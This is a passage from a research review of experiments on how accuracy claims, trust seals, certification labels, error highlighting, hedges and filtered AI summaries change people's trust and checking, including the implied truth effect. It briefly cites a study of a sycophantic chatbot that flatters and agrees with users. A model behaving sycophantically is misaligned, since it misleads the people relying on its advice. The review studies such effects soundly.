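| All | Any unsupported claim | Summaries | 24 of 100 | 76% |
| All | Any unsupported claim | Claims | 40 of 1,000 | 96% |
| All | Contradictions only | Claims | 10 of 1,000 | 99% |
| Simple only | Contradictions only | Claims | 2 of 500 | 99.6% |

All four figures are correct and describe the same filter. The shop owner's lease is complicated, so the most useful figure for them would be the share of unsupported claims in complicated leases alone, which the table doesn't include.

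Real vendors have made choices like these. AWS chose a removal rate, LexisNexis chose a promise about linked citations, and Pieces Technologies chose a rate for "severe" hallucinations. Any vendor has to choose some test, and a hospital may have good reason to care most about severe errors, so these examples don't show that the companies deliberately picked the most flattering option.

Picking the best of several results inflates the advertised figure even when each test is fair. Dranove and Jin describe a model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which every rating agency is unbiased but the published ratings are too high, because sellers collect several ratings and choose which to publish. Suppose a filter really removes 70% of errors, and three fair tests, differing only by chance, give 66%, 70% and 74%. If the vendor publishes only the 74%, its claim is four points too high. The exaggeration tends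 to grow with the number of tests, and customers who see one result don't know how many others the vendor left out.

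## Experiments with seals and accuracy claims on AI systems

A vendor's choice of figure matters only if the figure changes how people treat the tool. Researchers have tested whether it does by changing what they tell people about an AI system, such as by adding a seal or quoting an accuracy rate, while keeping the system the same. Li and Aral tested a notice about hallucination mitigation, but most seals in these experiments cover something broader, such as security, privacy or general trustworthiness.

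### Seals that raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk et al., 2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults about imaginary uses of AI. Each participant chose one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a real seal from a Swiss non-profit foundation, and rated the same two systems again with the seal. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones, and willingness to use the AI rose by 8 and 5 points respectively.

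The study's design may explain some of this rise. No control group rated the systems twice without a seal. Between the two ratings, participants were also asked whether a label would make people more likely to accept an AI's decision, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected.

The seal also gives little information about accuracy. Its 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction, and "reliability" includes things like keeping the service running. In 12 separate interviews, some people noticed this and said a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only 2 of the 12 thought the criteria for "fair user interaction" matched what they had expected from the name. But the interviewees' main worries about AI concerned their personal data, which the seal does cover. If the survey participants had the same worries, part of their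 extra trust was justified.

By contrast, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, showed a label to only some participants. In their first two experiments, people imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional system called MyJob to choose whom to interview. Some saw a simple certification label with a short explanation. In the second experiment, others saw a fuller label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The third experiment used the fuller label and added university admissions and recommendations for music and TV series. The table shows how much higher the ratings were with a label, on a scale from 1 to 7.

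| Experiment | Participants | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, recruited through social media and messages | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232, recruited the same way | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2 | Same experiment | Fuller | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846, chosen to match the British population | Fuller | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The experiments found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. The same simple label added about one point in the first experiment and two in the second. The third experiment had the best sample and found the smallest effect, even though its comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", which should have widened the gap.

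Participants in the third experiment also rated a second system, which had no label. Those who had already seen a labelled system rated the unlabelled one's competence at 3.9, compared with 4.2 among those who had not, and were less inclined to use it. Uncertified Airbnb homes in Los Angeles similarly lost revenue when certified ones appeared. But MyJob never assessed anybody, so these experiments could not test whether participants would accept wrong answers or check correct ones.

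### Explaining a null result

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study in which seals did not usually raise people's trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants wanted verification most, although they understood verification seals the least. Buyers may therefore value a claim like "provably truthful responses", which AWS has advertised, without fully understanding it.

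The most promising explanation for the different results is who issued the label. Scharowski and colleagues used a Swiss foundation's label with Swiss participants, and their interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the company. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts examined the system. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, found that consumers most favoured governments as certifiers of AI and preferred non-profit bodies to commercial ones.

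Not everyone cares who issues a label. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), nearly half the participants raised concerns about subjectivity, such as the possibility of someone bribing the authority behind a label, but one thought a good explanation mattered more than the publisher's name. It is also hard to prove that a seal's effect depends on trust in its issuer, because people who trust an institution may differ in other ways from people who don't. If the effect does depend on that trust, a vendor's badge for its own filter should raise trust less than these seals did.

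A seal may also have less effect when people do not understand it. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) mentions a 2008 study in which labels had no effect on trust, possibly because participants did not understand or recognise them. It also cites a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers (automated investment services) called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. This suggests that people can value certification in general without a particular label affecting their trust.

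Differences in stakes explain less. The seal in the Swiss survey raised trust by 9 points for high-stakes uses and 7 for low-stakes ones, but trust in the low-stakes uses started higher and had less room to rise. Participants had also picked their own scenarios. When de Almeida and colleagues assigned people to high or low stakes at random, the label's effect on trust in competence differed by only 0.04 points between the two groups. This is slightly worrying, because a label that raises trust equally for song recommendations and hiring decisions doesn't help users check more when the stakes are high.

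The studies on both sides asked people about their trust, so a gap between what people say and what they do can't explain the split either. But that gap does limit what any of the studies can show about reliance. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter its users and agree with them. A basic notice that it was an AI made no detectable difference to their opinion of it. Two warnings that were more explicit lowered trust by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect, but did not reduce the chatbot's influence.

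The comparison with seals is loose because warnings and seals may work differently, and advice about a personal dilemma has no source text to check it against.

### A checker the students knew

A university course is a good example of an issuer that people trust. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied a first-year economics course in Britain. For half of the course, 85 students received podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides that Google's NotebookLM had generated from the lecturer's documents. A teaching assistant whom the students knew checked every item against those documents and regenerated the weak ones. The materials carried the label "AI-generated and academically verified".

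Dang and Nguyen collected comments from 36 students and concluded that the label gave them a reason to engage with the material and did not stop them from scrutinizing it. Some of the comments suggest that students did scrutinize it less. One student had been "half-listening, waiting for a mistake" and then relaxed, and another could now concentrate on "understanding rather than fact-checking". A third reported becoming more critical. The students who relaxed were probably right to do so, because a competent person had already checked the material. One of them explained that he trusted the teaching assistant, not the AI.

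The exam results can't show whether the label led anyone to over-rely on the materials. In the half of the course with the labelled materials, students scored 2.34 marks out of 50 higher than the previous year's results predicted, but most of this difference came from a fall in marks in the other half. No group received the same materials without the checking or without the label, so the study can't separate the effect of either from the benefit of extra study materials.

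Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can outlast the checking behind it. Producing and checking each weekly set took about 30 minutes, most of it spent on checking. If the department generated five times as much material in the same total time, each set would get 6 minutes but carry the same label. A model update could also change the kind of errors the checker needed to look for. Students who had stopped checking would have no reason to start again. A filter label carries a similar risk if the vendor replaces the underlying model without recalibrating the filter.

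### Grades instead of badges

A badge shows only that a product has passed, while a grade can also show that it is poor. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with a low, intermediate or high grade for data security and privacy. The better the grade, the more people trusted the product and the less anxious it made them.

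*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) repeated the test with 100 people and a traffic-light label for general trustworthiness. Better grades again raised trust, as well as acceptance, intention to use the product and the price people thought it was worth. They did not raise people's opinion of the brand.

In both experiments, people rated an unlabelled product about the same as one with the middle grade. Like many receivers in the disclosure game that Jin, Luca and Martin ran, they didn't treat missing information as a bad sign. The participants who marked down an unlabelled system in the British experiment had read an explicit statement that it lacked a certificate. Someone browsing AI tools rarely sees one. Pfeuffer points out that a missing pass-or-fail badge may only mean that nobody has assessed the product, and prefers labels with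 several levels partly for this reason.

In the 2025 experiment, text labels produced more trust than graphical ones for the same grades, but people would pay a larger premium for a better grade when the label was graphical. This somewhat supports Collins's suspicion that the wording in the recruiter experiment mattered more than the percentages. Pfeuffer's products did not exist, so no grade could be too high, and the experiments can't show whether people trusted any label too much.

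### When users see the errors

Filter vendors advertise something closer to an accuracy rate than to a seal. The best-known experiments on such rates are in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. The experiments measured both how often participants followed the model and how much they said they trusted it. Participants trusted and followed the model more when told that its accuracy was high, but the effect shrank once they had learned how well it did in practice.

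The experimenters told participants how well the model had done. Users of AI summaries usually have to find this out by checking, and a high advertised accuracy rate may discourage them from doing so.

Seeing errors can also make people too distrustful. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) describes research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people distrusted an automated system more after watching it make mistakes, unless they had an explanation of why it might go wrong. The explanations also increased trust and reliance when they were unwarranted. A vendor that candidly explains why its filter misses some errors might therefore lead users to trust the filter more than they should.

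General information about an AI's reliability can also shift trust in the wrong direction. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) examined systems that expressed too much or too little confidence in their predictions. When participants had help recognising the miscalibration, they trusted both kinds of system less. Ratings of the overconfident AI's overall capability appropriately fell from 5.2 to 4.2, but ratings of the underconfident AI also fell, from 4.9 to 4.3, although it was right more often than its stated confidence implied. People seem to have lowered their ratings because they learned that something was wrong with the system, regardless of whether it was overconfident or underconfident.

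### Certified systems that fail

An experiment can detect over-reliance only if the AI gives some wrong outputs and the researchers record whether people accept them. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that researchers often use general trust ratings without linking them to evidence of the system's performance. The speed-dating experiments meet both conditions, since participants could follow a model that was sometimes wrong. Only one of the seven papers on AI seals, grades and verification labels meets both conditions.

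*Certified But Imperfect* (2026), by Wischnewski, Scharmann, Ridder and Krämer, reports an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The experiment varied whether the system had a certificate and how reliable it was. The main figures here are second-hand, from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the company OwnYourAI. Before using the system, people rated their trust in it at 3.53 on average if it had a certificate and 3.19 if it did not. Their vigilance averaged 3.67 with a certificate and 3.87 without.

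These differences faded once people had used the system. The certificate then had no direct effect on trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability had the strongest influence on both. An unreliable system still lost more trust if it had a certificate, but the effect was indirect. The certificate raised people's expectations, so poor performance disappointed them more, and greater disappointment was associated with lower trust. RC Trust (2026), the research centre behind the study, describes the certificates as raising expectations "beyond what the certification can guarantee". Part of the larger drop may reflect that certified systems started with more trust to lose.

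The reliance result was more favourable to certificates. When the system was unreliable, people followed its correct advice more often if it had a certificate. OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance, and it does help anyone who would otherwise have rejected good advice. But counting only the correct advice people followed leaves out how much wrong advice they accepted. If the AI is right in 14 cases out of 20, someone who accepts every answer without looking gets a perfect score for following correct advice, but also accepts all 6 errors.

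## How flagging some errors changes belief in the rest

A certificate covers a whole system, but some filters also flag individual doubtful claims and leave them in the answer instead of deleting them. The user then has to decide how much to believe the unflagged claims.

### What a missing flag is worth

If the detector is better than chance, users should believe unflagged claims a little more than before. Suppose a share e of all claims is false, and the detector flags a share s of the false claims and, by mistake, a share f of the true ones. The chance that an unflagged claim is false is then

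e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

If 100 of 1,000 claims are false (e = 0.10), a detector that flags 60% of false claims and 5% of true ones will flag 60 false claims and 45 true ones. That leaves 895 unflagged claims, of which 40 are false. The chance that an unflagged claim is false therefore falls from 10% to about 4.5%. This is slightly higher than the 4.3% in the earlier examples because the filter there never removed a true claim.

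A reader who was 90% confident in each claim should now be 95.5% confident in the unflagged ones. She is overconfident only if her confidence is higher than that. For instance, if she thinks the detector catches 90% of false claims, she will put the chance that an unflagged claim is false at 1.2%, when it should be 4.5%.

The 40 false claims become more credible along with the 855 true ones, because the reader can't tell them apart. So when people believe an unflagged falsehood more, that is a drawback of flagging, but it doesn't prove that they reasoned badly.

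The right value of s also depends on the kind of error. If the detector checks only against the lease, s is zero for the notice period that a later letter changed, so a missing flag should give the shop owner no reassurance. Errors a model makes consistently are also hard to catch. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring parts of an answer, notes that detectors based on consistency give their lowest uncertainty scores to false claims the model repeats every time.

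### The implied truth effect

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested how people respond to news headlines that have not been tagged as false. Facebook had begun tagging some false stories after the 2016 American election, but fact-checkers could check only a fraction of them. They might have found an untagged story true, or they might not have checked it yet. A rational reader who doesn't know which should believe untagged stories more than if no stories were tagged, as the formula also implies.

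In the first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no tags. For the other group, six of the 12 false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 100, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 22.0 to 18.7. Ratings of untagged headlines rose from 22.0 to 22.9 if they were false and from 53.0 to 54.2 if they were true. These increases were about a third as large as the drop for tagged headlines.

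A rise of one point doesn't look excessive. With half the false headlines tagged, only 6 of the 18 untagged ones were false, or 33% instead of 50%. Someone who knew this should have become much more inclined to believe an untagged headline they were undecided about. The comparison is rough because the ratings were not probabilities and participants didn't know how many false headlines the tags covered. Many may not have noticed the small tags.

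In the second study, researchers asked 1,568 people who were willing to share political content online whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. They told participants that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw a large red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Another group saw the same stamps plus a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The table shows how often participants said they would consider sharing each kind of headline.

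| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When the only stamps were "FALSE" stamps, people became more willing to share unstamped headlines, including false ones. The effect disappeared when some true headlines had stamps too. This fits the formula, because the eight unstamped headlines were then half true and half false, the same mix as in the control group.

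People were slightly less willing than the control group to share those eight, which the odds can't explain. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people consider more than accuracy when they decide what to share. An AI tool that marked verified claims might likewise stop users from assuming that every unmarked claim had passed a check, but it could make unmarked claims look worse even when they are sound.

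Asked a follow-up question, 38.3% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps said that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, although the instructions explained that these might be unchecked. Another 6.3% correctly wrote that the headlines could be either verified or unchecked. In the group that saw both stamps, only 16.0% thought the unstamped headlines had been verified. A modest average effect could therefore arise because a minority trusted the unstamped headlines far too much while many people hardly reacted.

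Flagging can also backfire overall if it reaches too few errors. Pennycook and colleagues put the break-even point at a third of false headlines, but the estimates from their first study imply about a quarter. If tags reach 26% of false headlines, the 3.2-point fall in belief in those headlines roughly cancels the 1.1-point rise in belief in the other 74%. A detector that catches 60% of false claims is well above this level. The calculation assumes that the rise is the same size at any level of coverage, but people might react less if they knew that fact-checkers reached few headlines.

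### Labels on AI-generated images

Most of the later tests use labels for AI-generated images. These labels indicate where a picture came from, but a false claim can just as easily appear beside a real photograph.

*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports an April 2025 experiment in which 877 German Instagram users saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered. One group saw three of the six AI images labelled "AI-generated", another saw three labelled "Misleading", and a control group saw no labels. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. Both labels lowered ratings of the labelled images by about 9 points out of 100, or 0.27 standard deviations. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 1.9 points, about a fifth as much.

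Some of that rise was justified too, because labelling half the AI images cut the AI share of unlabelled images from a half to a third. The rise was 2.4 points for real photographs and 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images, and the second figure could easily be chance. If the difference between the two is real, most of the extra belief was in real photographs, but Pawelczyk and colleagues had too few participants to establish this.

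Two larger survey experiments, with 11,044 respondents in all, had similar results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that people who saw labels on only some AI-generated media rated unlabelled content as more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe true claims that appeared with an AI image.

The clearest sign of too much belief comes from a study in which AI labels were unrelated to whether a post's claim was true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 social media posts. Twelve had AI images and twelve had images made by people, and each group had six true claims and six false ones. A post with an AI label was therefore no more likely to be false than one without. In the formula, s equals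 f, so the risk should not change.

Yet participants who saw the labels were more likely to believe false claims beside unlabelled, human-made images. A third group saw labels on only some of the AI images, and these participants were also more likely to believe false claims that appeared with the unlabelled ones. In everyday life, AI images may accompany false claims more often than real photographs do, so participants may have applied a rule of thumb that works better outside the study.

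Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have mistaken the labels for warnings about false claims, or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI images and away from ordinary deception, such as a real photograph used out of context. Misreading the labels in this way would be much like taking "hallucination-filtered" to mean "true".

### Studies that found no spillover

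Other experiments found little or no effect on unmarked items. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2019) found that "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags lowered belief in the headlines that carried them but did not affect belief in unlabelled headlines, true or false. The comparison excluded headlines that participants saw before their first tag, which could have diluted any effect. But the first study by Pennycook and colleagues found an effect of only about one point, which a study could easily miss.

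Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. In the first, one group saw labels on only half of the AI-generated headlines. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the labels did not affect responses to unlabelled headlines, perhaps because text and images affect people differently. Participants also did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false", so they had no strong reason to treat a missing label as a sign of truth, which may explain the result better.

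A total effect near zero can also result from two opposing reactions. *It Works When It Works* reports limited evidence of any spillover from AI labels on political images. Seeing labelled images made later unlabelled AI images seem more authentic, but it also made people more sceptical in general, and the two reactions almost cancelled out. An AI answer with several flags might have the same mixed effect, since users could infer from the flags both that the answer has been checked and that the model makes mistakes.

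These experiments indicate that people probably believe unmarked items slightly more when they understand a mark as a warning of falsehood. They don't show that readers usually believe unmarked items more than they should. They also measured beliefs and intentions, so they can't show whether people look less carefully at unflagged items.

### Tools that miss errors

Studies of editing and medical screening come closer to measuring how people check for errors, because they record which ones people find. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) compare results from the two fields in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*.

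In the editing experiment, published in 2005, Galletta and colleagues had 65 students correct a business letter in Microsoft Word. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 students and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed, and five correct passages that it flagged by mistake. One of the missed errors was "role-out" instead of "roll-out". The researchers also divided the students into stronger and weaker writers by their verbal scores on admission tests.

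As its makers intended, the checker helped weaker writers catch up with stronger writers on the errors it flagged, fewer of which they had corrected without it. But with the checker on, stronger writers failed to correct nearly twice as many of the errors it missed as they did without it, and did no better on these errors than weaker writers. Both groups also introduced errors into correct passages by following mistaken flags.

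The stronger writers lost the most because they had the most skill and stopped using it. Like the user whose filter removed only obvious errors, they could find the flagged errors without help, so the checker helped them little and led them to overlook other errors. Each combination of skill and software had only about 16 students, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The checker also missed as many of the letter's errors as it caught, and one that missed fewer would have done less harm.

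Similar results come from mammography, the use of X-rays to screen for breast cancer. Software can mark areas of an image that might show a tumour, and a human reader makes the final decision. Gadala and colleagues describe research by Alberdi and colleagues in which more skilled readers were more likely to miss a cancer the software had not marked than when they worked without it. The effect was smaller for less skilled readers. In related work by Povyakalo and colleagues, the software helped less skilled readers more, mostly with cancers that were easier to see. For cancers that were harder to see, it lowered the detection rate only among more skilled readers.

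Galletta and colleagues blamed laziness or overreliance on the software. Gadala and colleagues propose a different reason why skilled readers are hurt more when the software fails to mark an error. They suggest that a skilled reader notices something odd in a difficult case, hesitates, and then decides it is correct because the software didn't mark it. A less skilled reader wouldn't have noticed the problem anyway, so the missing mark doesn't affect their decision.

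The formula shows how this can happen to someone who is reasoning carefully. Suppose a reader thinks a faint shadow has a 50% chance of being a cancer. She knows that the software marks 90% of all cancers and 10% of harmless shadows, and it has not marked this one, so she lowers her estimate to 10%. But if the software marks only 30% of faint cancers, the correct figure is 44%. Her error is to use the average detection rate for a case that is harder than average. A lawyer could make the same error if he suspects a subtle misstatement in an AI summary but is reassured because a detector that is good at catching invented citations has not flagged it.

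Both explanations are plausible, but they call for different remedies. A user who has stopped looking needs a reason to look again, while a hesitant user needs to know which errors the tool tends to miss. Experience may not protect either of them, since some studies find that inexperienced users make more errors because of such tools and others find the opposite.

In a mammography study by Zheng and colleagues, readers missed more possible cancers in unmarked areas when the software gave more false alarms. By the formula, extra false alarms make an unmarked area slightly more suspicious, so a well-informed reader would have looked harder there. The extra marks may have distracted readers or given them too much to examine. A vendor that makes its detector flag more claims to catch more errors could therefore lose some of the benefit.

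Gadala and colleagues tested how sensitive such a tool should be by having 47 people edit texts with a simulated spell-checker. The best setting depended on both the user's ability and the difficulty of the text. On easier passages, the more sensitive setting cut more able users' errors by 30%. Participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting they had done better with, so a vendor can't rely on users' preferences to find the right threshold.

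### Filters that delete claims

These studies apply less directly to filters that delete claims. Whether the filter flags or deletes the other claims, 40 of the 895 that remain are false. But the reader of a filtered summary has no flagged claims to compare with the rest. Unless the tool shows that it removed something, any extra belief in the remaining claims has to come from the badge or from what she already knows about the filter.

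A notice such as "six claims removed" would bring back the contrast, but it should not always reassure her. Suppose a summary had 20 claims, and the filter usually catches 60% of false claims and removes no true ones. From six removals, she can estimate that the summary started with about 10 false claims, so about 4 of the remaining 14, or 29%, are false. This estimate makes sense when some summaries are much worse than others and she has no other information about this one. Many removals are then a reason to check the rest more carefully, even though they also show that the filter is working.

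Checking a summary also takes a different kind of effort. The students could find "role-out" by rereading the letter, and the missed cancers were in the images readers already had. A wrong notice period looks normal in a summary, so the shop owner can find it only by checking the lease.

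## How people use AI answers that are filtered, highlighted or cited

The shop owner's filtered summary contains no flags, so whether she opens the lease depends on how reliable the text looks to her. In several experiments, researchers changed AI answers by deleting errors, colouring doubtful claims, adding hedges or attaching links, and then recorded what people believed and did. These experiments measured separate steps in how people come to accept errors, including how often they check AI answers at all. In none of them did researchers describe an imperfect filter to its users and then count the errors those users accepted.

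### Removing or blurring errors

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a real hallucination filter. 148 IBM employees were asked to imagine they were journalists writing short biographies. Each read four biographies that ChatGPT had written about people they had almost never heard of. The originals contained 34 facts on average, and 43% of these were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, using only the biography and the person's Wikipedia page, which was linked from it.

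Each participant saw one of five versions of the text. The first was the original. The second showed wrong facts in orange, and the third showed correct facts in blue. The fourth replaced each wrong fact with "[..]". The fifth made wrong facts vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s".

| Version | Trust in the system (1–5) | Rated correctness (1–5) | Statements judged correctly | Biographies where participants opened the link |
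|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong facts in orange | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66% | 37% |
| Right facts in blue | 3.31 | 3.17 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong facts deleted | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90% | 56% |

Deleting or blurring the errors clearly raised trust. The evidence that it improved judgement is weaker, because the 86% and 90% differ significantly only from the 66% for the orange version, not from the 78% for the original text. Some improvement was also built into the design, since participants who read a cleaned biography had not seen the false statements they were asked to judge.

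The extra trust was not excessive, since participants rated the correctness of the cleaned biographies below 4 out of 5 even though the biographies contained no errors. They were error-free only because people, not software, had labelled every fact and the researchers had corrected the vague versions by hand. The experiment therefore can't show whether readers over-rely on the output of a real filter, which leaves some errors in.

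If the filter had caught three quarters of the wrong facts, about 4 of the remaining 23 facts in each biography would still have been wrong. A reader who didn't open the link could not have told this version from the perfect one, so trust might have risen nearly as much. Do and Geyer leave open how people would judge answers when the labels are sometimes wrong. They also warn that their findings don't apply to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions.

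Participants opened the link about equally often whether they saw the original text or a cleaned version. This is encouraging, but with only about 30 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a fall of 20 percentage points. If opening the link counts as checking, a fall from 58% to below 40% would cancel the benefit of a filter that removes 30% of errors. Participants also knew they would have to judge a statement after each biography, which gave them a reason to open the link that most readers don't have.

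Participants did not rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete than the originals. Do and Geyer suggest that participants couldn't tell what was missing because they didn't know the people. The shop owner would have the same difficulty if a filter had deleted the break clause from her summary. She might at least learn from a vague version that she must give "some notice", but she couldn't write her letter from that, so she would have to open the lease.

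### Highlighting doubtful claims

In the biography experiment, orange highlights marked every wrong fact, yet participants who saw them judged only 66% of statements correctly and opened the link for only 37% of biographies. Both figures are lower than for the original text, though the differences could be due to chance. Perhaps some participants read the colour as emphasis, or felt that with the highlights they did not need to check the facts themselves.

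Highlights worked much better in a shopping task. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the better of two SUVs for a delivery business by comparing their ratios of cargo space to length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5. On four easy comparisons, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and the AI group worked about twice as fast.

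On the fifth comparison, the AI tool tended to report the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. In the AI group, 47% chose correctly, compared with 93% of the group using the search engine. None of the participants who received a wrong answer rephrased the question or asked again about one of the cars. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable. People using a filtered tool are in much the same situation, because they see several good answers before a plausible wrong one.

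In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool built on the older GPT-3. For some, the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For others, it also coloured the remaining measurements green. On the hard comparison, 26% of those who saw no colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw red and green.

The colours worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Of the participants who saw colours and had put the whole comparison into one query, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question on the hard task, compared with 5 of 24 on the easy task before it. Without colours, only 2 of 19 did so on either task.

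The design favoured the highlights in two ways. The researchers chose a case in which the model's confidence in its wrong numbers was low, and they supplied the tool with the right numbers for any later query. When a real model repeats a mistake with high confidence, no red highlight appears and asking again doesn't help. Even with these advantages, more than 40% of the participants who saw the highlights chose the wrong car.

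Stated trust hardly changed. Participants rated the tool's reliability at 4.1 out of 5 without colours and at 3.8 or 4.0 with them, differences that could be chance. Trust ratings alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about checking in both experiments. Checking rose in this one although trust stayed about the same, and in the biography experiment checking stayed about the same although trust rose.

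The largest test of highlighting, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), measured trust rather than decisions. The researchers recruited 4,927 American adults in spring 2024 and showed them answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime. Six groups of about 800 people saw the same text presented in different ways. They rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

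One group saw AI answers with highlights that the researchers had added by hand, green for claims with a valid source and orange for claims that other online sources contradicted. Their average trust was 0.16 points lower than that of the group that saw plain answers. Each person saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower for the orange-only answers. If each kind made up about half the answers, then orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point and the mixture hardly affected it. These figures cast doubt on Li and Aral's conclusion that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence.

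Some of the fall was justified, because the orange claims were in dispute. But these answers had no links, so participants couldn't easily find out which side was right. They spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw plain text, which may mean they dismissed the answer instead of examining it.

### Hedges placed at random

The highlights in these experiments mostly fell on actual problems, but a real detector also flags true claims and misses false ones. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people respond to a warning that carries no information. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions online. Most of them saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that half of these answers were wrong.

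In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

| What participants saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
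|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, none hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: unhedged answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: unhedged answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Overall accuracy was 63.9% without hedges, 67.9% with impersonal hedges and 72.8% with first-person hedges, though the rise with impersonal hedges could be chance. The hedges were placed at random, so they couldn't help participants identify the wrong answers. They probably helped because participants were too trusting without them, accepting two thirds of the wrong answers, so almost any added caution was useful.

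The same hedges could do harm in a more accurate tool. According to the figures in the table, adding a first-person hedge raises users' accuracy by 8.4 points when the answer is wrong and lowers it by 3.0 points when the answer is right. Hedging at random therefore helps only if more than about 26% of answers are wrong, or about 43% for impersonal hedges. A filter that had cut the error rate to 4.3% would leave far too few errors for random hedges to help.

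The experiment also provides a small test of the implied truth effect, and it found no sign that hedges made people more likely to accept unhedged errors. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the group shown impersonal hedges got the question right about as often as people who never saw hedges, and the group shown first-person hedges did better. First-person hedges may remind people that any of the system's answers can be wrong. These breakdowns were exploratory, so the exact accuracy rates are uncertain.

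The same figures give a rough estimate of an imperfect filter's effect. If the filter had withheld two of the four wrong answers and none of the right ones, participants would have had to research those two questions themselves. People without AI got 64.7% of such questions right. If participants treated the other answers as before, their overall accuracy would rise from about 61% to about 69%. To cancel that gain, the filter would have to make people so trusting that they caught only about 1% of the remaining wrong answers, instead of 33%. This estimate applies to people who check as little as these participants did.

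Participants' trust again did not match their behaviour. Their beliefs about how trustworthy the system was did not differ significantly between the groups, but first-person hedges made people less willing to use it, with ratings falling from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A vendor whose model used such hedges might therefore lose customers, even if those who stayed made fewer mistakes.

### Links as reassurance and as a way to check

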